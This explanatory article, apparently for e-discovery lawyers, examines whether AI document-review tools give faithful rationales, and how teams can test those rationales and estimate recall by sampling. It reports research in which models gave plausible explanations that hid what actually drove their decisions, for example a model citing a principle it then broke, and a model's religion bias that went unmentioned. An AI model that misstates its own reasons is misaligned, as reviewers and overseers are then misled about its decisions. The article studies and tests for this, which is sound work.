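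Checking whether the cited reasons were true did not reveal the problem. The study measures this with AUROC, the probability that a check scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. For the smaller open models, a correctness check scored 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several. A language model approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong model detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

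In the pump case, suppose the instructions cover only emails about type A seals sent in 2024 or later. The tool marks a 2023 email about a type B seal not responsive and records the rationale that it falls outside the date range. The lawyers later extend the range to include 2023, and someone assumes from the stored rationale that the email is now responsive. It is still not responsive because it concerns a type B seal. The rationale was true but omitted this second reason.

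More advanced models more often gave explanations that could reverse the outcome, and the top five did so in 92% to 99% of denials with several reasons. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for four open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%, although many models still struggled when a denial had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every applicable rule also helped the open models that had room to improve. These gains show that models can get better at explaining rules they are given, but not that they have become better at reporting how they reached their own answers.

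### Whether the reason is enough to explain the call

Nguyen and colleagues look at the model's own answers and ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for them. They call such an explanation sufficient. Their test does not require a planted hint or a list of details chosen in advance, and it has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. The same model receives the explanation and writes other inputs that could have led to it.
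3. The model answers each of these new inputs.
4. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

For Ruiz's email, the model might take the rationale "The email reports that a pump seal leaked during a pressure test" and write ten other emails that fit it, from different people and about different leaks. If the model marks all ten responsive, the rationale seems to capture what mattered. If it rejects the ones from technicians whose names do not appear in the instructions, the rationale is incomplete.

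The model generates the alternatives itself, so they reflect its own interpretation of what the explanation covers. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a favorable setting for the model, but they still found that explanations were generally insufficient and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. Their results agreed with those of targeted tests, such as tests with planted hints, where both applied.

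They also proved that sufficiency depends on the range of inputs. If a model's answer can vary between inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one collection and insufficient for another. The rationale about the leak might be sufficient in a folder where Ruiz wrote every email, because her name appears in all of them, but it could be insufficient once the review includes the technicians' mailboxes. A faithfulness result from one set of custodians (the people whose files a party collects) therefore may not hold for another.

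### Evidence that explanations are informative

An insufficient explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues reason that reading a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions, and they measured how much it helped.

One of their tasks asks a model whether a patient has heart disease. The model reads a short profile, answers yes or no and explains its answer. The researchers then take another profile from the same dataset that differs from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They give a second model both profiles and the first answer, and it predicts how the original model will answer for the new profile. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers compare both predictions with the original model's actual answer.

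They summarize the results as the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

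The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The result held when the researchers changed the predictors and the prompts, and when they used the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations meant for users.

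This is good evidence that explanations carry some information about the model's behavior. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from self-knowledge. A sensible explanation might help only because it reminds the predictor what usually matters in heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. Predictions got slightly worse, with the NSG falling from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. The drop was consistent across all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged access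 to their own decision-making.

In the same figures, an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so any capable model that knew the question and the answer could have supplied most of what made the explanations useful. Similarly, an experienced reviewer who saw only Ruiz's email and the decision to mark it responsive could probably write a rationale almost as informative as the tool's.

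The averages also don't show how badly some explanations fail. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and roughly 6% to 9% for the larger ones they list. The rate for GPT-5.2, which is on Relativity's September 2026 list, was 7.7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it broke that principle by swerving into the men.

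Most readers would have accepted that explanation, because the principle is coherent and fits the first answer. Only the second answer showed that it was unfaithful. But most of the unfaithfulness in the study was less dramatic. In predicting incomes, for instance, the features most associated with misleading explanations were education and occupation, while race, sex and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and that the explanations were not generally hiding social bias.

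Some of the errors occur because models don't answer consistently. The researchers estimated the best NSG that a perfect predictor could achieve given this randomness. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the limit was 77.8% and the measured value was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

### Newer and larger models

The evidence on whether explanations become more faithful as models improve is mixed. Mayne and colleagues report that Siegel's team found that faithfulness tended to increase with model size. In their own data, Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but they saw no clear trend among the commercial models. They suggest that increasing size helps until models reach a modest level of ability, then helps little. More reasoning effort also brought limited gains.

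The clearest improvement is in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, where explanations became more complete as models became more capable. But those models were given the rules and the outcome. Finding every rule that applies is a reasoning problem, so more capable models should do it better. When a model explains its own decision, much of what it would need to report isn't written down anywhere, and reasoning harder about the document won't necessarily recover it.

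A review team therefore shouldn't assume that moving to a newer model makes the rationales more faithful. The new model may make better decisions and write more complete arguments for them, which would make its rationales more useful for checking individual documents. But the studies of commercial models give no strong reason to expect it to report more accurately what influenced those decisions.

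### From laboratory tasks to responsiveness calls

No published experiment seems to measure the faithfulness of rationales for responsiveness calls in a live review. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025), a survey, describes e-discovery research as focused on technical performance, ethics and privacy. Its examples include training open models to outperform commercial ones at judging document relevance. A model can become more accurate at that task without its stated reasons becoming more faithful.

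Existing studies establish that plausible explanations can omit what drove an answer, but that they often carry useful information anyway. Both findings recur across several tasks and many models, so they probably apply to review tools too. The percentages are much less transferable. For example, GPT-5.2's 7.7% does not imply that 77,000 of a million document review rationales would be highly misleading, because that figure describes how predictors fared on pairs of short, structured profiles that the researchers had selected for similarity.

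A review model receives written criteria, whereas the model in the heart disease task had to rely on its own idea of what matters. This difference could push the result in either direction. The criteria may lead the review model to base its decision on the right features, but they also give it wording for a convincing rationale, so it could repeat the definition of a seal failure even when something else prompted the decision.

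Most hint tests use plainly irrelevant cues, such as a suggested answer to an arithmetic question. In a review, the cues are already in the documents, and many are informative. An email from the engineer who ran the seal tests is more likely to concern seal failures than one from the payroll department. A model that gives her name some weight may be making a reasonable inference, and its rationale would be unfaithful only in omitting her name. The harm comes when the model relies on the name so heavily that it misses the same report when someone else sends it. None of the measures described above separates reasonable from harmful reliance, because they test what influenced an answer, not whether it should have.

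Explanations are even harder to test for documents marked not responsive. In a typical faithfulness test, researchers remove or replace a detail mentioned in the explanation. But the explanation for a nonresponsive document is often only that it contains nothing relevant, so there is no detail to remove. Researchers have to add a relevant detail and see whether the decision changes, and the result depends on which detail they add.

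Finally, many review calls may be too easy to need written reasoning. Tapwal and colleagues cite work by Lewis-Lim and colleagues on when a model's written reasoning guides its answer and when it only describes a conclusion the model had already reached. Ruiz's email is two sentences long and mentions a leaking seal in the first. A capable model could probably classify it correctly without a rationale, so even a rationale written before the score might not affect the score. But the model may need to work through a long contract's conditions and exceptions in writing to classify it correctly. If so, the rationale would be most closely tied to the call on complicated documents, where a two-sentence summary could also leave out the most.

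## How to test the reasons on the review's own documents

A review team can test its tool's reasons without access to the inside of the model. The team can change documents or instructions from its own review, run the tool again and compare the results.

The four tests below come from machine-learning research, not from court orders or ESI protocols (the agreements or orders that govern how parties search, review and produce electronic documents). Rule 26(g) does not mandate them, so running them is optional unless an order or protocol in the case requires it.

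The team should work on copies in a separate project. Otherwise an altered email could end up in the production, or lawyers could see results from a trial version of the instructions by default. The team should also decide in advance what counts as a changed call or a changed reason.

### Run the same documents again

Scores can change between identical runs, so the team first needs to measure how much they change when nothing has been edited. Suppose the team reruns 300 documents that the tool marked responsive, using the same text, instructions and tool version, and 9 of them (3%) come back as not responsive. In any later experiment on these documents, clearly more than 9 decisions would have to change before the team could attribute the difference to the edit.

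The team should also compare the rationales, but new wording alone is little evidence of a different reason. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a model graded the same 192 answers three times. Its verdicts never changed, but its written justifications did. A person therefore has to judge whether the reason itself is different. "The seal leaked" and "the seal failed under pressure" give the same reason for a decision on Dana Ruiz's email, while "the author ran the seal tests" gives a different one.

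If the decision stays the same but the reason changes, at least one of the two rationales may be incomplete. This can be harmless, because the email may contain two good reasons and a short rationale may have room for only one.

Stable results are not evidence that the reasons are faithful. A model that always relied on Ruiz's name but wrote about the leak would pass this test perfectly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, notes that researchers have extensively studied whether the models' verdicts are repeatable, but that several studies of the models' explanations never examined faithfulness.

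Changes in score are worth recording even when the decision stays the same. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel and Heess, 2024) criticizes earlier tests for counting only changed answers, and measures the shift in the model's probabilities for every possible answer. A review team usually can't see those probabilities, but it can see changes in the score, such as a drop from 4 to 2.

### Delete the cited passage

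A citation can support a decision without having led to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A simple way to look for that effect is to delete the cited text and run the document through the model again.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with models that check claims against a document, in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. The model gave a verdict and cited sentences, the researchers deleted those sentences, and the model checked the claim again, for four rounds of deletion. Ideally, it would switch to "not enough information" as soon as its evidence was gone. On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy after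 the first deletion and 22% after the fourth. The researchers think the models were relying on facts learned in training. A review model is unlikely to have learned the contents of a company's private emails that way, but it could rely on a name, a subject line or the review instructions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the team deletes every passage the tool cited from its 300 responsive documents, and the tool still calls 120 of them responsive. That is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 46%. The deleted passages may still have mattered to the tool's original decisions on those 120 documents, because the remaining text can support the same call. If a report describes the same leak in three places and the tool cited one, the report is still responsive after the deletion and the tool is right to say so. Deng and colleagues had the same difficulty, because their datasets marked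 enough evidence to settle each claim but not all of it.

A lawyer therefore has to read the text that remains in each of the 120 documents. Suppose 95 still contain responsive text and 25 do not. Those 25 are the evidence against faithfulness, since the model made the same decision with nothing left to support it. Its new rationales for them are worth reading closely, because it may have invented a leak or cited something it left out of the first rationales. Some of the 25 may still contain support for the decision, for example if the lawyer overlooked a revealing subject line.

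The 180 calls that changed also need checking before they count as evidence that the cited passages mattered. Deleting a passage can change a call for other reasons, such as making the next paragraph unintelligible. The control is to delete a randomly chosen uncited passage of equal length from each of the same documents. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Calls that changed, out of 300 | Outcome A | Outcome B |
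|---|---|---|
| Unchanged rerun | 9 | 9 |
| Random passage deleted | 30 | 165 |
| Cited passages deleted | 180 | 180 |

In outcome A, deleting the cited passages changed 150 more calls than deleting random text of the same length, so the calls probably depended heavily on those passages. In outcome B the difference was only 15, so the cited passages mattered little more than the random text. The team can't tell A from B if it runs only the main experiment. The control needs documents with enough uncited text to delete, which rules out Ruiz's two-sentence email.

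Researchers used deletion scores for years without comparing them against a random-text control. *ERASER* (2019), an early benchmark for text snippets offered in support of a model's output, helped make these scores standard. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same size. In 18 of 56 English test configurations that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random text. Those explanations were importance scores computed from the model's internals, so the rate is weak evidence about written citations, but a review team that used deletion scores without the control would face the same flaw in the method.

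Basu and Chakraborty also found that the result can depend on how the text is removed. For one model and task, explanations beat the random selections 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 43% of the time when they replaced them with words from other examples. A team could repeat part of its test with neutral filler in place of the citations. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) describes a similar control, in which the researchers replaced the text that contained the answer with other text of the same length. One version of their model then declined to answer in 41 of 97 cases it had answered before, and shorter input could not explain the change.

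After the deletion, the model in aiR Review may still predict "relevant" but find nothing to quote, and Relativity then returns an error for missing citations. If the team counts these errors as changed calls, the citations will look more faithful than they are.

### Add or remove a cue that should not decide the call

Deleting text tests the passages the tool cited, while adding text can reveal an influence that the rationale never mentions. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a model's input until its answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. In one example, a model had to say how the description "a tall person in a suit" related to a sentence about a man in a black suit. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed from neutral to contradiction, but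 the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a larger version of this test on decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They made two copies of each application that differed in one detail and looked at the pairs that received different decisions. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

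A lawyer's name on an email is an obvious cue to test, since copying a lawyer does not by itself make a business email privileged. Suppose the team takes 200 ordinary business emails that its tool called not privileged, adds an in-house lawyer to the copy line of each, and runs them again. The instructions list her as counsel so that the model can identify her. In this invented example, the tool changes its decision to privileged for 30 emails, and 12 of the 30 new rationales (40%) mention the lawyer. The 95% interval is wide, about 25% to 58%, because it is based on only 30 rationales.

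Some of those calls would have flipped anyway. Suppose an unchanged rerun of the same 200 emails turns 8 of them privileged. Subtracting these leaves about 22 flips that the lawyer's name caused. Nobody can tell which 22 they are, so the share of rationales that admit the influence is uncertain even before sampling error:

- If all 12 mentions belong to the 22, the share is 12/22, or 55%.
- If 8 of the mentions belong to emails that would have flipped anyway, the share is 4/22, or 18%.

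The team should also check that the extra flips aren't due to chance. Suppose 5 emails turned privileged in both runs, 25 only in the run with the lawyer added, and 3 only in the unchanged rerun. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used, leaves out the emails with the same result in both runs and compares the 25 with the 3. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

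Rationales that don't mention the lawyer count against faithfulness, but some of them have an innocent explanation. Suppose an email ends "Can you check this is OK?" Adding a lawyer to the copy line may turn that sentence into a request for legal advice. The model could then cite the question as its reason, and a lawyer might agree. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can make the model focus on another part of the input. They guess that this is rare but did not test it. A team can reduce the problem by choosing emails, such as delivery schedules, that contain nothing that could pass for a legal question.

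As a further control, the team can add an accountant to the same 200 emails. If about 30 calls flip again, the model is reacting to an extra recipient rather than to a lawyer. The team also needs a rule for what counts as a mention. Arcuschin and colleagues counted paraphrases and implicit references, but not reasoning that repeated a detail without using it to justify the decision. By that rule, "seeks input from counsel" counts, but a bare list of recipients does not.

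As in the hint tests, the 170 emails whose decisions didn't change provide almost no evidence about their rationales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also notes this limit.

Many of the 30 calls would probably still be wrong even if all 30 rationales had named the lawyer. But a lawyer who reads "privileged because counsel is copied" can see the mistake at once, and might miss it if the rationale described the email as confidential advice.

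The team could also run this test by removing a cue. They could take Ruiz's responsive emails about leaks and replace her name with the name of a technician the instructions don't mention. If many more calls change than when the tool is rerun on the original emails, it is probably missing real leak reports from technicians.

### Drop one criterion from the instructions

The team can also leave the documents alone and change the instructions. Suppose the instructions call a document responsive if it concerns seal failures, customer complaints or a change of seal supplier. The team finds 100 documents whose rationales rely only on the supplier criterion, deletes that criterion, and runs them again. In this invented example:

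- 74 documents become not responsive, as the rationales would lead a reader to expect.
- 14 stay responsive, with new rationales that correctly point to another criterion.
- 12 stay responsive although no remaining criterion covers them.

The 12 count against the original rationales, because the calls didn't need the criterion those rationales cited. A new rationale that still cites the deleted criterion would be another bad sign, though it could also come from a background paragraph that still mentions the change of supplier, or from the model's own idea of what a lawsuit about pump seals covers. The 14 are mostly harmless, since a complaint about a new supplier's seals can meet two criteria at once.

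The closest published experiment reversed criteria instead of deleting them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small open model decide whether answers to health questions met a written criterion. They then had a language model rewrite the criterion to mean the opposite and left the answer unchanged, so the verdict should always have reversed. It reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty despite a manual check, and the researchers didn't examine the judge's explanations in this experiment. Still, a review team shouldn't assume that its tool follows every sentence of its instructions.

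The control is to delete a criterion that none of the 100 rationales mentions, such as customer complaints. If that changes nearly as many calls, the tool is reacting to the edit itself. Han and Kim (2026) used a similar control in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They had a model rewrite the grading criteria that model judges disagreed about most, and compared the result with the same edits to an equal number of randomly chosen criteria. The targeted edits made the judges agree more with each other, but not with human graders. Similarly, a team whose reruns become more consistent after it rewords its instructions still has to check the calls against lawyers' decisions.

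### What a pass or a failure allows the team to claim

Suppose adding the lawyer's name had changed no more calls than rerunning the tool with nothing changed. The team could then say that adding this lawyer to the copy line had no detectable effect on the tool's privilege calls in a sample of 200 business emails, with a particular version of the tool and instructions. It could not conclude that the rationales are faithful, or that the result holds for outside counsel, emails written by a lawyer, or a model the vendor installs later.

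Even if a team ran all four tests and passed, the model could still rely on a cue that nobody thought to try. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), in which models edited inputs to change their own decisions, similarly concludes that those edits are useful evidence of what a model relies on, but not direct access to its reasoning.

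*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness evaluations are unsuitable for the explanations models give of their own answers. A team that accepts this can still report what happened to the review decisions when the input changed. The objection is to concluding from those results that a rationale does or doesn't describe the model's reasoning.

A failed test also supports only a narrow conclusion. If the lawyer's name changes the model's decisions and the rationales don't mention it, the team has learned not to trust those rationales about lawyers on the copy line. The team could add to the model's instructions that copying a lawyer is not enough to make an email privileged, then test the new wording on different emails, because it wrote that wording with the first 200 in mind. People could also check every email the model called privileged where the only lawyer was copied.

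### Whether the tests are worth the cost

Each document needs three runs (an unchanged rerun, a main test and a control). The invented examples use 300 responsive documents, 200 emails and 100 supplier documents, so they need 1,800 runs, which is less than 0.2% of the runs in a million-document review. Most of the cost is the time lawyers spend preparing the edits, reading what remains of the documents and deciding what each rationale relies on.

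More thorough tests quickly add model runs. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) removed one source at a time to see which ones affected a model's answer. With ten sources, each question took about 11 runs, so they left this step out of their full evaluation of 7,405 questions. Removing one paragraph at a time from a long contract would add runs in the same way. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided about a third of their runs by testing in stages and stopping when a result was already clear or had little chance of becoming significant.

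A skeptical lawyer could object that testing the reasons is unnecessary because a correct call doesn't need a faithful reason. The other side wants the responsive documents, so if people check a random sample and find the calls accurate, it hardly matters whether the model relied on the leak or on Ruiz's name. This is mostly right for a fixed collection and a large enough sample. The sample measures errors directly, whatever caused them, and no test of the reasons can replace it.

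But a tool that makes the right call for the wrong reason may make wrong calls on documents the sample barely covered. Suppose the technicians wrote 2,000 of the million documents. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about three of theirs, and the tool could miss most of their leak reports with little effect on the overall error rate. The risk is greater if the technicians' mailboxes arrive after the team has finished sampling, because then the sample contains none of their documents. Replacing Ruiz's name in a few dozen emails could expose the problem before anyone runs the new mailboxes through the tool.

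## What sampling shows, and how written reasons can distort it

A lawyer can learn something about why the tool made its decisions by testing its rationales, but not how many responsive documents it missed. To estimate that, people have to read a random sample. Even an expert's general impression of the review is no substitute. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers ran keyword searches on a collection they knew well. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, but they had found only about 20%.

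### Estimating recall

Suppose a tool reviews 204,444 documents, the size of the collection in the lawsuit Schulte v. LinkedIn. (The other numbers here are invented.) It marks 50,000 of them responsive, which leaves 154,444 in the null set. Lawyers code a random sample from each group. In the sample of documents marked responsive, 80% really are responsive, so precision is 80%. In the null-set sample, 3% are responsive, so elusion is 3%. Recall follows from these two figures and the sizes of the groups:

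- found = precision × documents marked responsive
- missed = elusion × documents in the null set
- recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

The tool found about 40,000 responsive documents and missed about 4,633, so recall is 40,000 ÷ 44,633, or roughly 90%. The table compares this with a review that has the same precision and elusion but marks only 10,000 documents responsive.

| | 50,000 marked responsive | 10,000 marked responsive |
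|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Documents in the null set | 154,444 | 194,444 |
| Responsive documents missed | 4,633 | 5,833 |
| Recall | 90% | 58% |

The number of missed documents is similar in both columns, but it is a much larger share of the relevant documents when the review found only 8,000. So an elusion limit like the one the parties agreed on in James v. Cerebras does not by itself guarantee any particular recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which elusion is 5% and recall is only 55%.

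A team can also draw a single random sample from the whole collection, which Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for most reviews. In another of their examples, a sample of 1,600 documents contains 400 responsive ones. The review had found 350 of those, so recall is 87.5%. This method measures the final result, including any calls that people changed during quality control.

They think the right recall target depends on the stakes of the case and on other figures, such as precision, so a review isn't always finished when recall reaches 75% or 80%. A review with 95% recall but 10% precision includes nine irrelevant documents for every responsive one.

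### How many documents to read

In a large collection, the sample size needed to estimate a percentage is approximately

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the expected percentage, m is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At that level, if the team repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. A team that has no idea what to expect sets p at 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,400 documents. The size of the collection hardly affects this number. Accounting for a collection of 204,444 documents lowers it by only about 30.

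But this margin applies to a percentage of the whole sample, while recall is a percentage of the responsive documents only. In the review with 58% recall, about 7% of the collection is responsive. A random sample of 2,400 would contain only about 160 responsive documents, so the margin for recall would be nearly 8 points. If the team drew all 2,400 from the null set, it could estimate elusion at 3%, give or take 0.7 points. Recall would then lie between about 53% and 64%, assuming the team already knew the precision.

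A promise of "95% confidence and a 2-point margin" can therefore leave recall very uncertain. A team that expects elusion of about 3% can put 3% into the sample-size formula instead of 50% and need only about 280 documents. The resulting range for elusion would be 1% to 5%, which in the same review is consistent with recall anywhere from 45% to 80%.

Ahmadia and colleagues correct a related misunderstanding. People in the trade often say that a sample of 385 documents is enough to estimate recall within 5 points, but all 385 must be responsive. If 7% of the collection is responsive, the team would have to read more than 5,000 documents to find that many. The same arithmetic can be used to check other people's claims. An example disclosure that Ahmadia and colleagues suggest gives recall of 78%, plus or minus 4 points, from a sample of 1,200 documents. For that margin, about 410 documents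 in the sample must be responsive, which would require about a third of the collection to be responsive.

Recall is hardest to measure in collections with few responsive documents. In one of the article's examples, an early sample suggests that 10,000 of 500,000 documents are responsive, and the review marks 8,500 as responsive. Lawyers read 1,500 documents from the null set and find 10 responsive ones. Estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% interval is 41% to 83%. This calculation also treats the 10,000 figure as exact, even though it came from a sample. The team could avoid relying on that figure by measuring precision directly. The example implies precision of about 79%, which would narrow the range to roughly 53% to 80%.

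If a null-set sample of n documents contains no responsive ones, the true elusion could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For a sample of 300, that upper limit is 1%. In a null set of 194,444, that could mean 1,944 missed documents, and a review that had found 8,000 responsive documents could have recall as low as 80%.

A random sample also counts every responsive document equally, whatever its importance. In the review that found 40,000 responsive documents, the tool could miss 500 crucial leak reports and lose only about one percentage point of recall. Johnson, in *Generative AI in eDiscovery Review*, a post for the e-discovery company Purpose Legal, argues that language models should handle rare types of document better than TAR, because TAR may see too few examples to learn from. He concedes that this depends on how well the lawyers write the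 criteria. A team worried about a particular group of documents, such as the technicians' mailboxes, can use stratified sampling, which means drawing a separate random sample from that group.

### Why reading the rationales is no substitute

In the review with 58% recall, the 5,833 missed documents are scattered among 194,444 documents. Each missed document has either no rationale or one that supports the wrong decision. For example, the rationale for the message "Mine did the same thing yesterday" might be that it mentions no seal. This is true, and it reads much like the correct rationales for thousands of lunch invitations. A lawyer would have to open the message, and probably the one before it, to see the mistake.

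A lawyer could sensibly look for missed documents by searching the null set's rationales for phrases such as "unclear which equipment" and reading the matching documents. The team should produce any responsive ones. But the lawyer chose where to look, so the number found doesn't show how many remain elsewhere.

Having people check every document the tool marked responsive doesn't solve the problem either. Grossman and Cormack (2021), a lawyer and a computer scientist who study document review, cite research showing that manual screening after predictive coding raises precision but lowers recall. The screeners never see the null set, so they can't raise recall, and they lower it whenever they wrongly remove a responsive document.

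### What the rationales add

Rationales are more useful for improving a review than for measuring it. In *How to Scale Defensible Generative AI Results for Document Review*, a post on Relativity's blog, Traylor presents them as a qualitative check alongside the statistics. She recommends testing the instructions on a small set of documents before running the tool on the whole collection.

On a set like this, rationales can reveal ambiguous instructions. If the model counts leaks from a badly clamped test rig as seal failures in some rationales and as equipment problems in others, the instructions probably don't cover such leaks. The lawyers can confirm the gap by reading their instructions before they reword them, so this check works even if the rationales don't accurately describe how the model made its decisions.

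The gains from rewording may be small, though. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) revised the instructions for 27 text-labeling tasks and had a language model label the same texts again. Accuracy usually rose modestly, mainly because precision improved. If document review behaves similarly, rewording will remove more irrelevant documents than it recovers missed ones. The study is two years old, so current models may respond differently. A rationale can also omit a second reason for a decision, as Arunkumar V found with eligibility rules, so correcting the sentence it points to may not change the decision. The team has to rerun the documents to find out.

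Rationales can also help a team sort errors by type. Suppose a null-set sample contains 40 missed documents. According to the rationales, the tool treated 22 as being about test equipment and found too little context in 11 short replies. The other 7 rationales have nothing in common. The team might reword the instructions to address the 22 and have people read the short replies together with the messages they answer. These groups are only a guess about the causes, since the stated reason may not be the real one. If the new wording doesn't change the decisions on most of the 22, the guess about them was probably wrong.

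After the team has used a sample this way, it needs a new one to measure the result. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that testing a model on the documents used to tune it overestimates its performance. They also quote advice that whoever writes the instructions should not code the control documents or learn what is in them. Otherwise the lawyers could keep rewording the instructions to fit those documents, with little benefit to the rest of the collection.

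Rationales and citations can help settle disagreements. If a lawyer marks a long report not responsive and the tool cites a leak on page 40, the lawyer can turn to page 40 and correct the mistake. This is helpful when the team is deciding what to produce, but risky when it is coding a validation sample, because the lawyers' codes for that sample are supposed to be an independent standard for judging the tool.

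### Coding the sample with the tool's answer in view

Suppose a validation sample contains 100 responsive documents and the tool found 70 of them. Lawyers who code the sample correctly, without seeing the tool's answers, will measure recall at 70%. Now suppose they read the tool's reasons first, and those reasons persuade them to code 15 of the 30 missed documents as not responsive. The sample now seems to contain only 85 responsive documents, and measured recall rises to 70 ÷ 85, or 82%, although the tool found the same 70 documents.

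Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured an effect of this kind. Crowdworkers labeled excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels against each group's answers using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

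GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Its labels were the same both times, so the whole increase came from differences in the human answers. The suggestions also made the theme "basing decisions on data" appear more common. Unaided annotators found it in 4 excerpts, and annotators with suggestions found it in 19. A similar shift in a document review would distort the estimate of how many responsive documents the collection contains.

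Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to prevent this. The unaided group confirmed about 40% of GPT-4's labels, while the groups that saw the suggestions confirmed at least 81%, including the group that knew their source. The suggestions made people more confident in their work but no faster.

Some of the new labels may have been right, because a suggestion can alert a reader to something they overlooked. The annotators were also crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less easily swayed. A lawyer who knows the case would probably resist more of the suggestions. However, the annotators saw only labels, while a review tool also gives reasons for its label, which may make the label more persuasive.

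### Rechecking only the disagreements

Measured recall can rise even if the lawyers first code blind, without seeing the tool's calls or rationales. Suppose they code 1,000 documents blind and then compare their codes with the tool's calls. The right-hand column shows the correct answers, which the team doesn't know.

| Lawyer and tool | Documents | Really responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say responsive | 70 | 67 |
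| Only the tool says responsive | 20 | 6 |
| Only the lawyer says responsive | 30 | 24 |
| Both say not responsive | 880 | 12 |

The lawyers coded 100 documents as responsive, and the tool found 70 of them, so measured recall is 70%. 109 documents were actually responsive, and the tool found 73 of them, so true recall is 67%.

Now the lawyers recheck the 50 disagreements with the tool's rationales in front of them, and they settle every one correctly. They add 6 responsive documents that the tool had found and they had missed, and remove 6 others that they had wrongly marked responsive. The sample still seems to contain 100 responsive documents, but 76 of them now count as found by the tool, so measured recall rises to 76%. This estimate is further from the truth than the first one, even though every correction was right, because the lawyers did not recheck the 12 responsive documents that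 both they and the tool had missed.

If the rationales also lead the lawyers to mark 10 of the 24 responsive documents the tool missed as not responsive, the sample appears to contain only 90 responsive documents. Measured recall is then 76 ÷ 90, or 84%.

Rechecking disagreements can correct lawyers' mistakes, which can make the tool look worse than it is. If the lawyers and the tool had both missed only 2 of the same documents instead of 12, true recall would have been about 74%, and 76% would have been a better estimate than 70%. But a team that rechecks only the disagreements can't know how many documents both missed, so it can't tell which estimate is better.

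Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this kind of second look. Reviewers first code the sample blind. They then see the original calls on the documents where they disagree and may change their codes, and the team logs every change. The blind first pass and the log are valuable safeguards, because anyone with the log can work out what recall was before the changes. But reviewers reconsider only conflicts, so every change makes the tool look better. Ahmadia and colleagues also warn that rationales may increase overreliance. The three authors who work for Relativity have an interest in how the tool scores, although the log makes the effect of the changes easy to check.

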